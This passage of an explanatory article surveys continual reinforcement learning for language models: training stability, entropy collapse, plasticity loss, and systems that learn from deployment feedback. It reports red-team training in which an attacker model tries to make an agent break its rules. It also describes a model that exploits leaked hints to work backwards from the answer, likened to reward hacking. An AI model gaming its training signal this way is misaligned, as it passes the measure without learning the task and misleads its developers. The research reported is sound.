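The first factor compares the training and serving copies of the old weights, and the second measures staleness. Suppose the serving copy gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training copy of the same weights gives it 0.48, and the current policy gives it 0.60. The first factor is 0.48/0.50 = 0.96, the second is 0.60/0.48 = 1.25, and the full ratio is their product, 1.2.

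This account was tested on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. The model was served with 8-bit numbers and trained with 16-bit ones to make the test hard. With one update per batch, the most stable method was the basic policy gradient with the ratio correction. Training quickly collapsed when the correction was removed.

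With two or more updates per batch, training also required clipping and routing replay, in which the trainer reuses recorded choices of experts instead of letting the router choose again. Replaying the training software's choices worked best at two updates per batch, while replaying the serving software's choices worked better at four and eight. The drawback of replay is that it trains a policy with fixed routes, whereas the deployed model chooses its own.

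*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) proposed replaying the serving software's choices. Zheng and colleagues found no benefit from this with one update per batch, contrary to the earlier result. They suggest the earlier experiments were too short and too easy to show the difference, since they lasted at most 180 steps and used 16-bit serving.

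Researchers disagree about whether the ratio is essential. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) argues that stability comes from limiting the update, at least when the data is nearly on-policy. But in its experiments, a method with neither ratios nor clipping was stable only with a strong KL penalty. Both findings may be right, since Zheng and colleagues removed the correction in a setting where the two copies differed unusually strongly.

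According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the disagreement also changes during training, and repeatedly halving the learning rate keeps it at a safe level. This suits a run with a planned end. In a continual loop, the learning rate would soon reach its preset minimum and stay there, and the model might then learn too slowly to keep up with its users.

### Two rounding failures at Cursor

Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, 32 billion of which are active for each token. It uses 4-bit numbers in its expert layers to generate answers quickly. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how two details of this arithmetic made reinforcement learning diverge.

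A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software stores scale factors that stretch those values to fit the data. The standard version of the format uses one overall scale for the whole batch. One token with a large value changes how the software rounds all the others, so each token's result depends on the rest of the batch. The shared scale also let information about later tokens reach earlier ones, which biased the updates. Cursor's engineers gave each token its own scale, which took slightly longer to compute but solved both problems.

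The other failure came from using approximate division, which is faster on graphics chips than exactly rounded division. When the engineers used it to convert numbers to the 4-bit format, training diverged after roughly a hundred steps. They had used it with an 8-bit format since the first Composer without trouble.

In a live loop with one step per five-hour cycle, such a fault would stay hidden for about three weeks.

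Cursor combines several of the other remedies. It changes weights partway through attempts, as PipelineRL does, and replays the serving software's expert choices. It ignores a recorded choice if that expert is implausible under the trainer's own router, which further reduced the largest mismatches. The trainer uses the 4-bit format when it recomputes an answer's probabilities, so that they match the serving copy's. It computes the weight changes in 8 bits, because serving has no such step.

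### When a policy stops exploring

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the policy tries. Entropy measures how varied its choices are:

$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

Four equally likely actions give an entropy of 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy falls to 0.17. Entropy collapse is a drop like this that happens too early, so the policy settles on one way of doing things before it has found better ones.

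The process reinforces itself because rewarded actions become more likely, which leaves less probability for the alternatives. The model then tries those alternatives less often and has fewer chances to be rewarded for them. With 16 attempts per problem, an approach with a probability of 1% turns up at least once for about 15% of problems, compared with 1.6% if its probability is 0.1%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a search agent fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

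*BAPO* (2025) found that as the training data got older, entropy fell faster, clipping affected more tokens and training became less stable. The ordinary clipping rule may also contribute to the fall in entropy. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the upper limit on the probability ratio is 1.2, so one batch can raise a common token's probability from 0.80 to 0.96 but a rare token's only from 0.010 to 0.012. Many developers therefore raise the limit, for example to 1.28. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) found that this prevents entropy collapse, but that performance still stalls later. It also describes the opposite failure, entropy explosion, in which the policy becomes so random that noise obscures the reward signal.

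*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes most of the decline in entropy to tokens with a positive advantage, so its remedy is to change how much weight these tokens get in training.

Falling entropy isn't always a sign of trouble. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) saw it fall in all their experiments, including the successful ones. Two runs with different batch sizes had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the one with larger batches did much better on other tests. During Composer 2's training, both the average score and the best score from several attempts improved, so the model wasn't just repeating solutions it already favoured.

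These runs all had a fixed purpose, though, and a policy loses little by settling on the best way to solve a fixed set of problems. If a live assistant's users start to want something else, the assistant has to try alternatives before anyone can reward them, and it usually gets only one attempt per request.

### The longest stable runs

Some of the longest stable runs with published details used ScaleRL, a training recipe that Khatri and colleagues developed at Meta. One run trained a model with 8 billion weights for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. Another trained a larger mixture-of-experts model for 7,100 steps. An earlier project, ProRL, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for about 2,000 steps.

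The recipe combines known methods. It uses PipelineRL with a maximum lag of 8 updates, caps importance ratios, and computes the model's final layer in 32-bit numbers. Without these changes, training became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The 32-bit final layer alone postponed the instability to about 6,000 hours, and capped ratios alone postponed it to about 7,000. The 32-bit layer also raised the estimated ceiling on accuracy from 52% to 61%.

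Many of the failures were linked to answers that hit the length limit and were cut off. In runs with 768 answers per update, training usually became unstable once 10–15% of answers hit the limit, and performance didn't recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-weight model, the share of answers that hit the limit stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training.

Khatri and colleagues also predicted the second half of their longest run from the first. They fitted the curve

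$$\frac{R_C-R_0}{A-R_0}=\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_C$ is the accuracy after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ the accuracy at the start and $A$ the ceiling. With their values of $C_{\text{mid}}\approx10{,}900$ and $B=1.70$, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The prediction was accurate, which is good evidence of stability. But the second half of the run added only about 5% of the total gain, so it mostly tested whether training stays stable when there is little left to learn.

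### Why a live service is a harder test

ScaleRL's main runs trained repeatedly on the same roughly 53,000 mathematics problems, and a program checked every answer. In such a run, a sudden fall in reward means that something has gone wrong with the model. In a live service, reward may also fall because the requests have become harder. Suppose a coding agent succeeds at 90% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. If the share of hard requests rises from 50% to 70%, its success rate drops from 55% to 41% without any change in the model. A shift towards easier requests could hide a collapse. An operator would need a fixed set of test problems to tell the difference, and those problems would gradually stop resembling what users ask.

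Laboratory researchers can also let training runs fail. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, much of it to compare training recipes, some of which became unstable. Song and colleagues recommend finding safe settings by testing several combinations of learning rate and refresh interval, including some that collapse. Each test covers one model on one set of problems. If a deployed service's requests and rewards change, settings that were safe at launch might later cause collapse, and the operator can't rerun the deployment to find better ones.

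When a laboratory run fails, engineers can restart it from a checkpoint with a lower learning rate. Cursor saves the weights, completed groups of attempts and snapshots of the simulated computers, so a failed job can continue from where it stopped. When Composer 2 began to do all its work through the terminal or to write long chains of reasoning into code comments, Cursor's engineers added rewards to discourage this. A live service can also restore old weights, but it can't take back the answers its users have already received, and the requests that set off the collapse may still be coming in.

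Updating less often avoids some of these problems. Cursor's five-hour cycle removes most of the staleness, but not the mismatch between serving and training software. However, at one update per cycle, a live model would need more than four years to make as many updates as ScaleRL's longest run.

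## Networks that lose the ability to learn

A training run that never collapses can still fail slowly if the network loses plasticity, which is its ability to learn. A coding model has forgotten something if it gets worse at Python while learning Rust, but it has lost plasticity if it then needs ten times as many examples to learn the next language. Either problem can occur without the other. A network with fresh random weights knows nothing but learns easily, and a network that has lost plasticity might keep its old skills but pick up no new ones.

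### Two thousand pairs of pictures

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to make a long sequence of tasks. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, a small image network made 250 passes through 1,200 pictures, or 3,000 updates, and was then tested on 200 others. It kept its weights for the next task, except those in the output layer, which were reset.

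The tasks don't get harder over time, so a falling score means the network is learning less well. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the test pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates it did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a fall from 89% to 77% on a task where guessing gets 50%.

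In a second experiment, a larger network trained on pictures from 100 categories, with five categories added at a time. It kept training on the old categories, so forgetting played little part. Up to 40 categories, its earlier training helped it beat a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After that it fell behind, which a shorter test would have missed, and with all 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

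### A robot that could not relearn to walk

Dohare and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", to walk forwards. They trained its policy, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy gradient method that developers also use to train language models on human feedback. Every 2 million time steps, the researchers changed the friction between the robot's feet and the floor to a value between 0.02 and 2.00, so the robot had to adapt its gait.

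Before the friction first changed, the robot learned to walk well. On average over 100 runs, it then did worse with each new level of friction.

Even when the floor's friction stayed constant, the reward collapsed after rising for about 3 million steps, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode. Forgetting made it lose a gait it had already learned, and it couldn't learn one again because of loss of plasticity. Researchers typically end experiments like this after 3 million steps, about when the decline began.

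The finding extends beyond one robot and one algorithm. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that agents cycling through a series of Atari games lost the ability to learn good policies. These agents used value-based methods, which learn to predict rewards. Juliani and Ash (2024) wrote in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* that on-policy methods such as PPO had received less attention.

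### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same on the 2,000th task as on the first, and only the weights differ. Dohare and colleagues therefore looked for properties that random starting weights have and weights trained on many tasks lack, and found three.

Some units stop working. Each unit in these networks outputs the sum of its weighted inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. If the sum is negative for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, so training can't make it active again. After 800 tasks with scrambled pictures of digits, up to 25% of the units had stopped working this way.

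The weights also grow. Large weights tend to make the loss very steep in some directions and almost flat in others. No single step size suits both, so learning slows down.

Finally, the units become too similar. The researchers measured this with the effective rank. They calculated it by applying the entropy formula from the previous section to the strengths of the independent patterns in a layer's output, then raising $e$ to the result. Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern accounts for 97% of the total strength and the other three for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could.

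These are correlations, and they don't explain every case. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training, worsened plasticity loss without worsening any of the three measures.

Adam, the usual optimiser in deep reinforcement learning, did particularly badly, with about 60% of the units dead. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the standard settings, the first average reacts to a new gradient a hundred times faster than the second. If a weight's gradient has long been 1 and suddenly jumps to 100, the weight moves by 3.3 times the learning rate, compared with 1 times before the jump. With both settings at 0.99, the averages react at the same speed and the weight moves by only 0.2 times the learning rate. Matching the two speeds made PPO's decline less severe but didn't stop it. *An Analysis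 of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), a robotics study, considers optimisers that go further by limiting the size of each step.

### Resetting the least useful units

If random starting weights make a network easy to train, adding new ones during training could help it keep learning. Dohare and colleagues propose doing this with continual backpropagation, which gives new random weights to a few units at a time. Each training step goes as follows.

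1. Update all the weights by gradient descent as usual.
2. Add one to every unit's age and update its usefulness score $u$ with the rule

$$u\leftarrow0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k|w_k|$$

   where $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are the weights that carry it to the next layer. A unit that outputs 0.5 through weights of 0.2, −0.4 and 0.1 contributes $0.5\times0.7=0.35$ at this step.

3. In each layer, count the units older than a set age. Multiply their number by a small replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
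4. When the total passes 1, reset the unit with the lowest score among those old enough, and subtract 1 from the total.
5. Give the reset unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. Its age and score also go back to zero.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it has no effect on the network's output until training changes them. Without the age limit, its low score would make it the next unit replaced. Resets are rare, with about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units at a replacement rate of 0.00001.

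On the picture pairs, continual backpropagation kept its performance over 5,000 tasks and beat every other method the researchers tried. It also made good use of past learning, reaching its best accuracy on the 5,000th task after ten passes through the pictures, while a new network needed about 125. With the 100 categories, it matched retraining from scratch. For the robots, the researchers combined it with a mild L2 penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero. With this combination, the robot on the constant floor kept improving for all 50 million steps.

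The paper concludes that only methods with a continuing source of randomness keep a network plastic indefinitely, but its results only partly support this. On the picture pairs, an L2 penalty alone kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. The penalty worked less well with the robots. A strong penalty stopped the decline in most cases but left the ant stuck with a mediocre gait, and a weaker one didn't prevent the decline.

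The method takes little computation, but it adds settings to choose. In the robot experiments, the results were sensitive to the replacement rate, and without the L2 penalty they were very sensitive to the settings in general.

A more serious limitation is that the method doesn't reduce forgetting and might add to it. The score reflects only recent data, so if a unit goes unused for 500 updates, its score falls to 0.7% of its earlier value. A unit that matters only for a rarely spoken language could therefore have the lowest score in its layer. Dohare and colleagues suggest a score that reflects a longer period but didn't test one.

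### Does this happen to large language models?

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and they started from random weights. A large pretrained model has far more units to spare.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested ordinary language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights. Each model learned to predict text from 5 billion tokens each of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, and then started again with English. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and threw the copy away.

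At first, the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese, because the other languages had taught them something useful. Eventually every model got worse at it. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle and the 83-million-weight model after the seventh. The point at which decline began roughly followed

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling a model's size therefore postpones the decline by about 77%. The formula puts the start at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. This agrees with work by Springer and colleagues, which the paper cites. They found that billion-weight models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining, but saw no consistent effect at that point in models with 7 billion. For a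 trillion weights the formula gives around 540 trillion tokens, though that extends the line to a model over 3,000 times larger than any in the experiment.

Abrupt changes of language weren't necessary. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together.

The effect is real but small. Differences in how much each language helped with Vietnamese often hid it, and the researchers had to select and smooth their measurements to locate its start. The usual explanations, inactive units and growing weights, didn't account for it. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive, but in the 12-million-weight model the number of inactive units stopped increasing while learning kept getting worse. In another model, the weights shrank during the decline. These results all come from next-token prediction, in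 which every token provides a target. Reinforcement learning provides much less information per token and may reduce a network's ability to learn at a different rate.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) address the question more directly in *When RL Fails after SFT*. They trained two copies of a model with 4 billion weights to imitate mathematics solutions, one for 2 passes through the data and the other for 32, then gave both the same reinforcement learning with GRPO. The scores are percentages, averaged over mathematics and other subjects.

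| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of imitation | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes of imitation | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The overtrained copy started slightly ahead but finished behind. Its gradients were larger during reinforcement learning, yet its weights changed less. To repair it, Liu and colleagues averaged its weights with those of the original model, then restored the original values of the few units most responsible for its overconfident predictions. The gain of 12.1 points is large partly because the repair had lowered the starting score. Averaging alone brought the final score to 17.0, so it accounted for most of the repair's benefit.

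The results were mixed for a model with 8 billion weights. On a test of customer-service tasks, the overtrained copy ended at 70.3% on the shop tasks, compared with 78.3% for the moderately trained copy, but it did better on the airline tasks (19.9% against 16.1%).

This is evidence that a pretrained language model can become hard to improve by reinforcement learning. But the damage came from 32 passes of imitation, and it may reflect a loss of exploration more than a loss of plasticity. The overtrained copy's entropy was 0.024, compared with 0.184 for the other copy, so it rarely tried anything new that could earn a reward. The repair also requires the original model, which is one reason for an operator to keep it.

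Reinforcement learning can also do harm that resembles a loss of the ability to learn. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that it can reduce the number of problems a language model can solve, and attributes this mainly to interference, in which continued practice on problems the model could already solve makes it worse at others.

There is little direct evidence that large pretrained models lose plasticity during long reinforcement learning. ScaleRL's stable runs of more than 7,000 steps are mildly reassuring, but a good score on familiar mathematics problems doesn't measure how fast the model would learn something else afterwards. The robot models' sequence of 30 tasks is probably also too short to settle the question, since the image networks benefited from their past training for a while before they declined.

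### Sutton and Javed's proposed cure

Richard Sutton, who co-authored the continual backpropagation work and shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning, called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking", as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. The company wants its agents to learn from a single stream of experience, without storing or replaying data, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts.

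In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. Sequoia is an investor in Sutton's Oak Lab, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*. His cure combines a supply of new random units, as in continual backpropagation, with a separate step size for every weight, which the network learns as it goes. If a conversation gives two weights a gradient of 1, a weight with a step size of 0.1 moves by 0.1, while one with a step size of 0.00001 moves by only 0.00001. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would change only the few that ought to change. EWC and CPO have a similar aim, but using them requires knowing where one task ends.

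Javed accepts that Cursor's updates to Tab and Composer are continual learning, but objects that they work only with large batches from many users. An update from one example damages what the model already knows, so users cannot teach their own copy something specific without competing with everyone else's preferences.

The published evidence for the proposed remedy is modest. *Swift-Sarsa* (2025) shows that learned step sizes improve performance on a small control problem with a linear model. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, Oak Lab's first research post describes NetworkIDBD, a version for neural networks that learned a real pattern without also fitting the noise, as ordinary gradient descent did. Neither result shows a large language model keeping its old skills while it learns new ones. Continual backpropagation, which Sutton cites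 in the interview, addresses plasticity, but the paper that introduced it says it doesn't address forgetting. Sutton says he hopes to combine the two parts well in the next couple of years.

The fix would also be expensive to try at full scale. Javed doubts that developers could switch an existing model to the new algorithms, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. They would have to train a new foundation model from scratch, and he expects results to get worse before they improve.

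The alternative is to keep large pretrained models and change the training a little. Its supporters can point to Cursor's small gains with live users and to robot models that hardly forgot earlier tasks. On plasticity, work from Sutton's own group partly supports them, since continual backpropagation is ordinary training plus an occasional reset. Hernandez-Garcia, who also worked on that method, and colleagues suggest trying similar resets in language models and pulling the weights more strongly towards zero. They haven't tested either, and their formula gives reason not to rely on size alone. The case for entirely new methods rests more on forgetting and on learning from one user at a time, where small changes have achieved less.

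Starting again, as Cursor did with Composer 2.5, lets developers avoid weights that no longer learn well, but it discards whatever the old weights had learned from users. To decide when a restart is worth that loss, an operator could use the Vietnamese test, training a copy of the live model on a held-out task every few hundred updates and comparing its progress with that of the originally released version.

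## Language agents that learn from experience they cannot repeat

Oak Lab wants its agents to learn from a single stream of experience. Most reinforcement learning on language models relies instead on trying the same task many times, which is practical only in simulation. A deployed agent that has emailed a customer can't go back and try a different email.

GRPO doesn't work when the model can attempt a task only once, because it compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. With only one attempt, that average is the attempt's own reward, so the advantage is zero whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

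When an agent can't repeat a task, the trainer needs something other than repeat attempts to compare the reward with. REINFORCE++ uses the average reward over a batch of different tasks, while PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. Both methods still summarize each attempt as a single number.

With on-policy self-distillation, a model learns more from one attempt if some text explains how the attempt went. The method works like Cursor's targeted textual feedback, with this text as the hint, but it can cover the whole attempt instead of a single step.

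### Training behind a chat interface

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", presents a system built around these methods. A developer connects an existing agent by changing the one line of code that sets where it sends its chat requests.

1. The server answers the agent's requests with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, plus a LoRA adapter.
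2. It stores each reply and its reward in a replay buffer, which holds up to 512 records.
3. Once the buffer holds 32 records, a trainer on a second chip starts drawing random batches of 32 and updating the adapter.
4. The server loads each new adapter as it becomes ready.
5. The trainer discards a record after a set number of updates, or sooner if the buffer is full.

An update took 5 to 10 seconds and a conversation 30 to 60, so training in the background didn't hold up the agent.

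The agent had to obey a system prompt with several rules. Another model, the attacker, wrote up to three messages to try to make it break a rule. After each message, a program checked the agent's reply, and the attacker used the result to improve its next message. Without training, the agent withstood 54.3% of attacks limited to one message and 27.2% of attacks with up to three.

Training used 100 of these scenarios, in five blocks of 20. After each block, Fallah and colleagues tested the current checkpoint on all five blocks. In the table, "transfer" is the average score on blocks the model hadn't trained on yet, and "forgetting" is the average drop on earlier blocks from their best score to their last. For the comparison without weight updates, they put feedback from earlier scenarios into the system prompt, up to 20,000 tokens. All figures are percentages or percentage points, averaged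 over nine runs.

| Method | Transfer | Forgetting | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2 |
| Feedback in context | 28.3 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 8.3 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 5.4 | 49.0 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2 | 4.2 | 75.2 |

The transfer score is the fairest measure, because the final score covers scenarios the model had already trained on. A rise from about 27% to 61% is large for a model that had at most 300 replies to learn from, since each scenario had no more than three attacks.

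The forgetting score is less informative because it covers only earlier blocks of the same task, so it would miss a decline in, say, coding. Every user message in the experiment was an attack, and the feedback the teacher received on failures identified the message as one. The model may have become more suspicious of honest users, which none of the tests would have detected.

Fallah and colleagues also needed trial runs to find good settings for each method. If the learning rate was too high, the policy collapsed within one or two blocks (at most 40 scenarios).

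### How far replay takes it from on-policy learning

The trainer reuses old records because new ones are scarce. The table shows the final score for different limits on how long the trainer kept each record, measured in updates.

| Method | 1 update | 5 updates | 25 updates | 50 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE++ | 31.2 | 35.8 | 43.9 | collapsed |
| Self-distillation | 45.3 | 52.1 | 68.4 | 75.2 |

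CLaaS is therefore only loosely on-policy at its best settings. All the records come from the agent's own behaviour, but a record can be 50 versions old when the model last learns from it. Importance ratios, which the trainer caps at 2, correct for some of the difference between the old version and the current one. If Cursor's loop made one update every five hours, a record 50 versions old would date from more than ten days earlier.

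Self-distillation gained 48 points over the untrained model, and about 30 of them depended on keeping records for 50 updates instead of one. Keeping records for longer also lets the trainer make more updates from the same conversations, so this difference doesn't mean that old data is better than new data.

Fallah and colleagues attribute self-distillation's tolerance of old data to its teacher, a slowly moving average of the model's own recent weights. The kind of training signal probably helps too, because the teacher can provide a target for the next token whichever version of the model wrote the text so far, whereas a reward scores only what that version did.

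### Lessons instead of rewards

CLaaS still needs a program to judge each reply. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* describes a method from Microsoft that uses no reward. Real environments often return only text, such as an error message, and the developer's servers usually can't access the user's computer to run more attempts. Each round goes as follows.

1. The deployed model does its task, and the system saves the transcripts.
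2. The model reads the transcripts one by one and writes general lessons, adding them to a list. It repeats this ten times with different random choices, which produces ten lists.
3. The trainer takes a second set of transcripts and cuts each one just before each of the model's replies.
4. At each cut, the model writes a new reply without seeing any lessons. A frozen copy of it reads one of the lists and calculates its own probabilities for every token of that reply. Training moves the model towards them.
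5. The updated model goes back to the users and collects new transcripts.

The fourth step minimises

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\frac1{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid e,x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the transcript up to the cut, $e$ is a randomly chosen list of lessons, and $y$ is the reply, which has $|y|$ tokens. The average is over cuts, lists and replies. The replies come from the current model, so they are on-policy, but the transcripts before them come from the model as it was at the start of the round.

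At each token, the resulting update has the same form as a policy gradient whose advantage is $\ln(\pi_{\text{teacher}}/\pi_\theta)$, with the teacher's probabilities used in place of a reward. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the advantage is $\ln3\approx1.10$, and the token becomes more likely. If the model gives it 0.5 and the teacher 0.1, the advantage is about −1.61, and the token becomes less likely.

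The researchers tested this on two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The instructions left out the rules, so the model had to work them out by playing. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Game and source of experience | No experience | In context | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
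| Frozen Lake, own lessons | 7.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| Frozen Lake, lessons from a larger model | 7.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| Sokoban, own lessons | 7.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 |
| Sokoban, raw transcripts | 7.5 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

The model did better after training on the lessons than when it was given them in context. The researchers suggest it did better because training applied the lessons to situations the teacher hadn't used when writing them. Lessons from a larger model helped less than the model's own, perhaps because they described strategies the smaller model couldn't carry out.

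Later rounds brought further gains, and by the third round the model's replies in Frozen Lake were about 30% shorter than at the start. The test of forgetting covered two rounds of 20 updates each, and the model's score on IFEval, the test of following instructions, stayed close to its original level. When the teacher wrote the replies instead, which made the data off-policy, the score clearly fell. The on-policy result is encouraging, but it comes from a model with 1.7 billion weights, one unrelated test and 40 updates.

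Nobody checks the lessons, and some of the published ones are wrong. One Sokoban lesson describes the box as an obstacle, and another is to walk to the target square. The win rate still rose, perhaps because other lessons were useful, such as that invalid moves can end the game. When the lessons are in the context, the prompt includes a warning that they are only guesses. After training, the model follows them without that warning, and a developer can no longer delete a bad one.

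### Learning from the user's next message

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on both the outcomes and the corrections in its conversations with users. A judge model uses the user's next message to score the assistant's previous reply as 1, 0 or −1. If the message explains what was wrong, such as "You should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint for self-distillation, which gives the model far more to learn from than the score alone.

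Wang and colleagues call the part that uses scores GRPO. But they have only one reply per prompt and use its raw score as the advantage, so the advantage isn't adjusted for how hard the request was.

A language model played three users with different preferences. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them mentioned these preferences in their opening message. The table shows the average number of sessions the assistant needed before its first replies satisfied the user three times in a row. Mem0 and Cognee store notes without changing the model's weights.

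| Method | One model for all three users | One model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Weight updates had a clear lead only when users shared a model. For one user at a time, they were no faster than notes and used eight GPUs for a model with 4 billion weights. The notes also worked surprisingly badly, since a single note written after the first complaint could have solved the problem by the second session. Either these systems wrote poor notes or the small model used them poorly.

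The experiment measured the assistant's style, but not whether its work was correct or whether it lost other skills. Wang and colleagues warn that misleading corrections could poison the model, and that a model trained on one person's conversations may reveal private information.

### When the teacher knows too much

Short games and homework questions are easy tests of self-distillation. Ronak Malde, whose company Trajectory is building a platform for learning from production data, reported that training became unstable on longer tasks in a talk published by AI Engineer, *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026). The model had about 120 billion weights, and the tasks took 50 to 100 tool calls. Its accuracy varied erratically, and it began to make mistakes in its tool calls.

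One cause is that the model and its teacher drift apart. The teacher has a hint and would take a different route, but it has to give feedback on the route the model took. If they agree on 98% of steps, the chance that the model is still on the teacher's route is 90% after 5 steps but only 13% after 100. Once they diverge, the teacher's feedback keeps favoring turning back. Malde found that training made words such as "wait", "maybe" and "but" more common, until the model mostly hesitated.

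Trajectory measures the KL divergence between model and teacher at each step and uses it to set how much that step counts in training. Training can then concentrate on the first mistake if the model goes wrong at the start, or, if the model later recovers, give little weight to the steps between the mistake and the recovery.

Hints can also leak the answer. In one of Malde's examples, the hint for a mathematics problem revealed that the last three digits were 000, and the model learned to start from 000 and construct an argument that led there, which won't help on the next problem, when it doesn't know the answer. This resembles reward hacking, because the model improves on the training measure by skipping the work it should have learned to do.

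A second language model can rewrite the hint to prevent this. For example, if a user can't log in because an access token has expired, the rewritten hint is only to search the logs. Another option is to compare the teacher's probabilities after half the hint with those after all of it, and moderate the update accordingly. Malde says that with these remedies the 120-billion-weight model did better on a set of long office tasks than one trained by reinforcement learning, but the published talk includes no scores.

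Malde calls the current practice "pseudo-continual". Data arrives as customers use a product, but training happens in separate batches, after which Trajectory uploads the new model.

### Do the weights need to change?

An agent can also learn by keeping its old transcripts in the context window. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared this with weight updates under the same conditions in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026). Their agent, a model with 9 billion weights, worked through 109 tasks in four settings: a code repository, a set of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

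| Method | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8 |
| Self-distillation | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 37.0 |
| Transcripts in context | 49.4 |
| Transcripts and self-distillation | 48.2 |
| Transcripts and GRPO | 51.6 |

The transcripts gave most of the benefit. The best policy for choosing them kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out. Adding GRPO to this policy raised the average by 2.2 points, which is small next to standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. But GRPO also raised the average with each of the other three policies, by 1.1 to 6.3 points.

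The agent stopped looking up how the apps worked because it could read transcripts of its earlier attempts instead. With transcripts, it also became careless and often submitted database code without running a query first. GRPO brought much of this checking back, apparently because attempts that included it earned more reward.

These results are almost the reverse of those from CLaaS, where self-distillation did best and feedback in context didn't help. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. An agent that returns to the same code repository can reuse what it knows about the files, whereas each scenario in CLaaS had a new combination of rules. Mirtaheri and colleagues also put complete successful attempts in their agent's context, while Fallah and colleagues included attacks and verdicts but left out the agent's own earlier replies.

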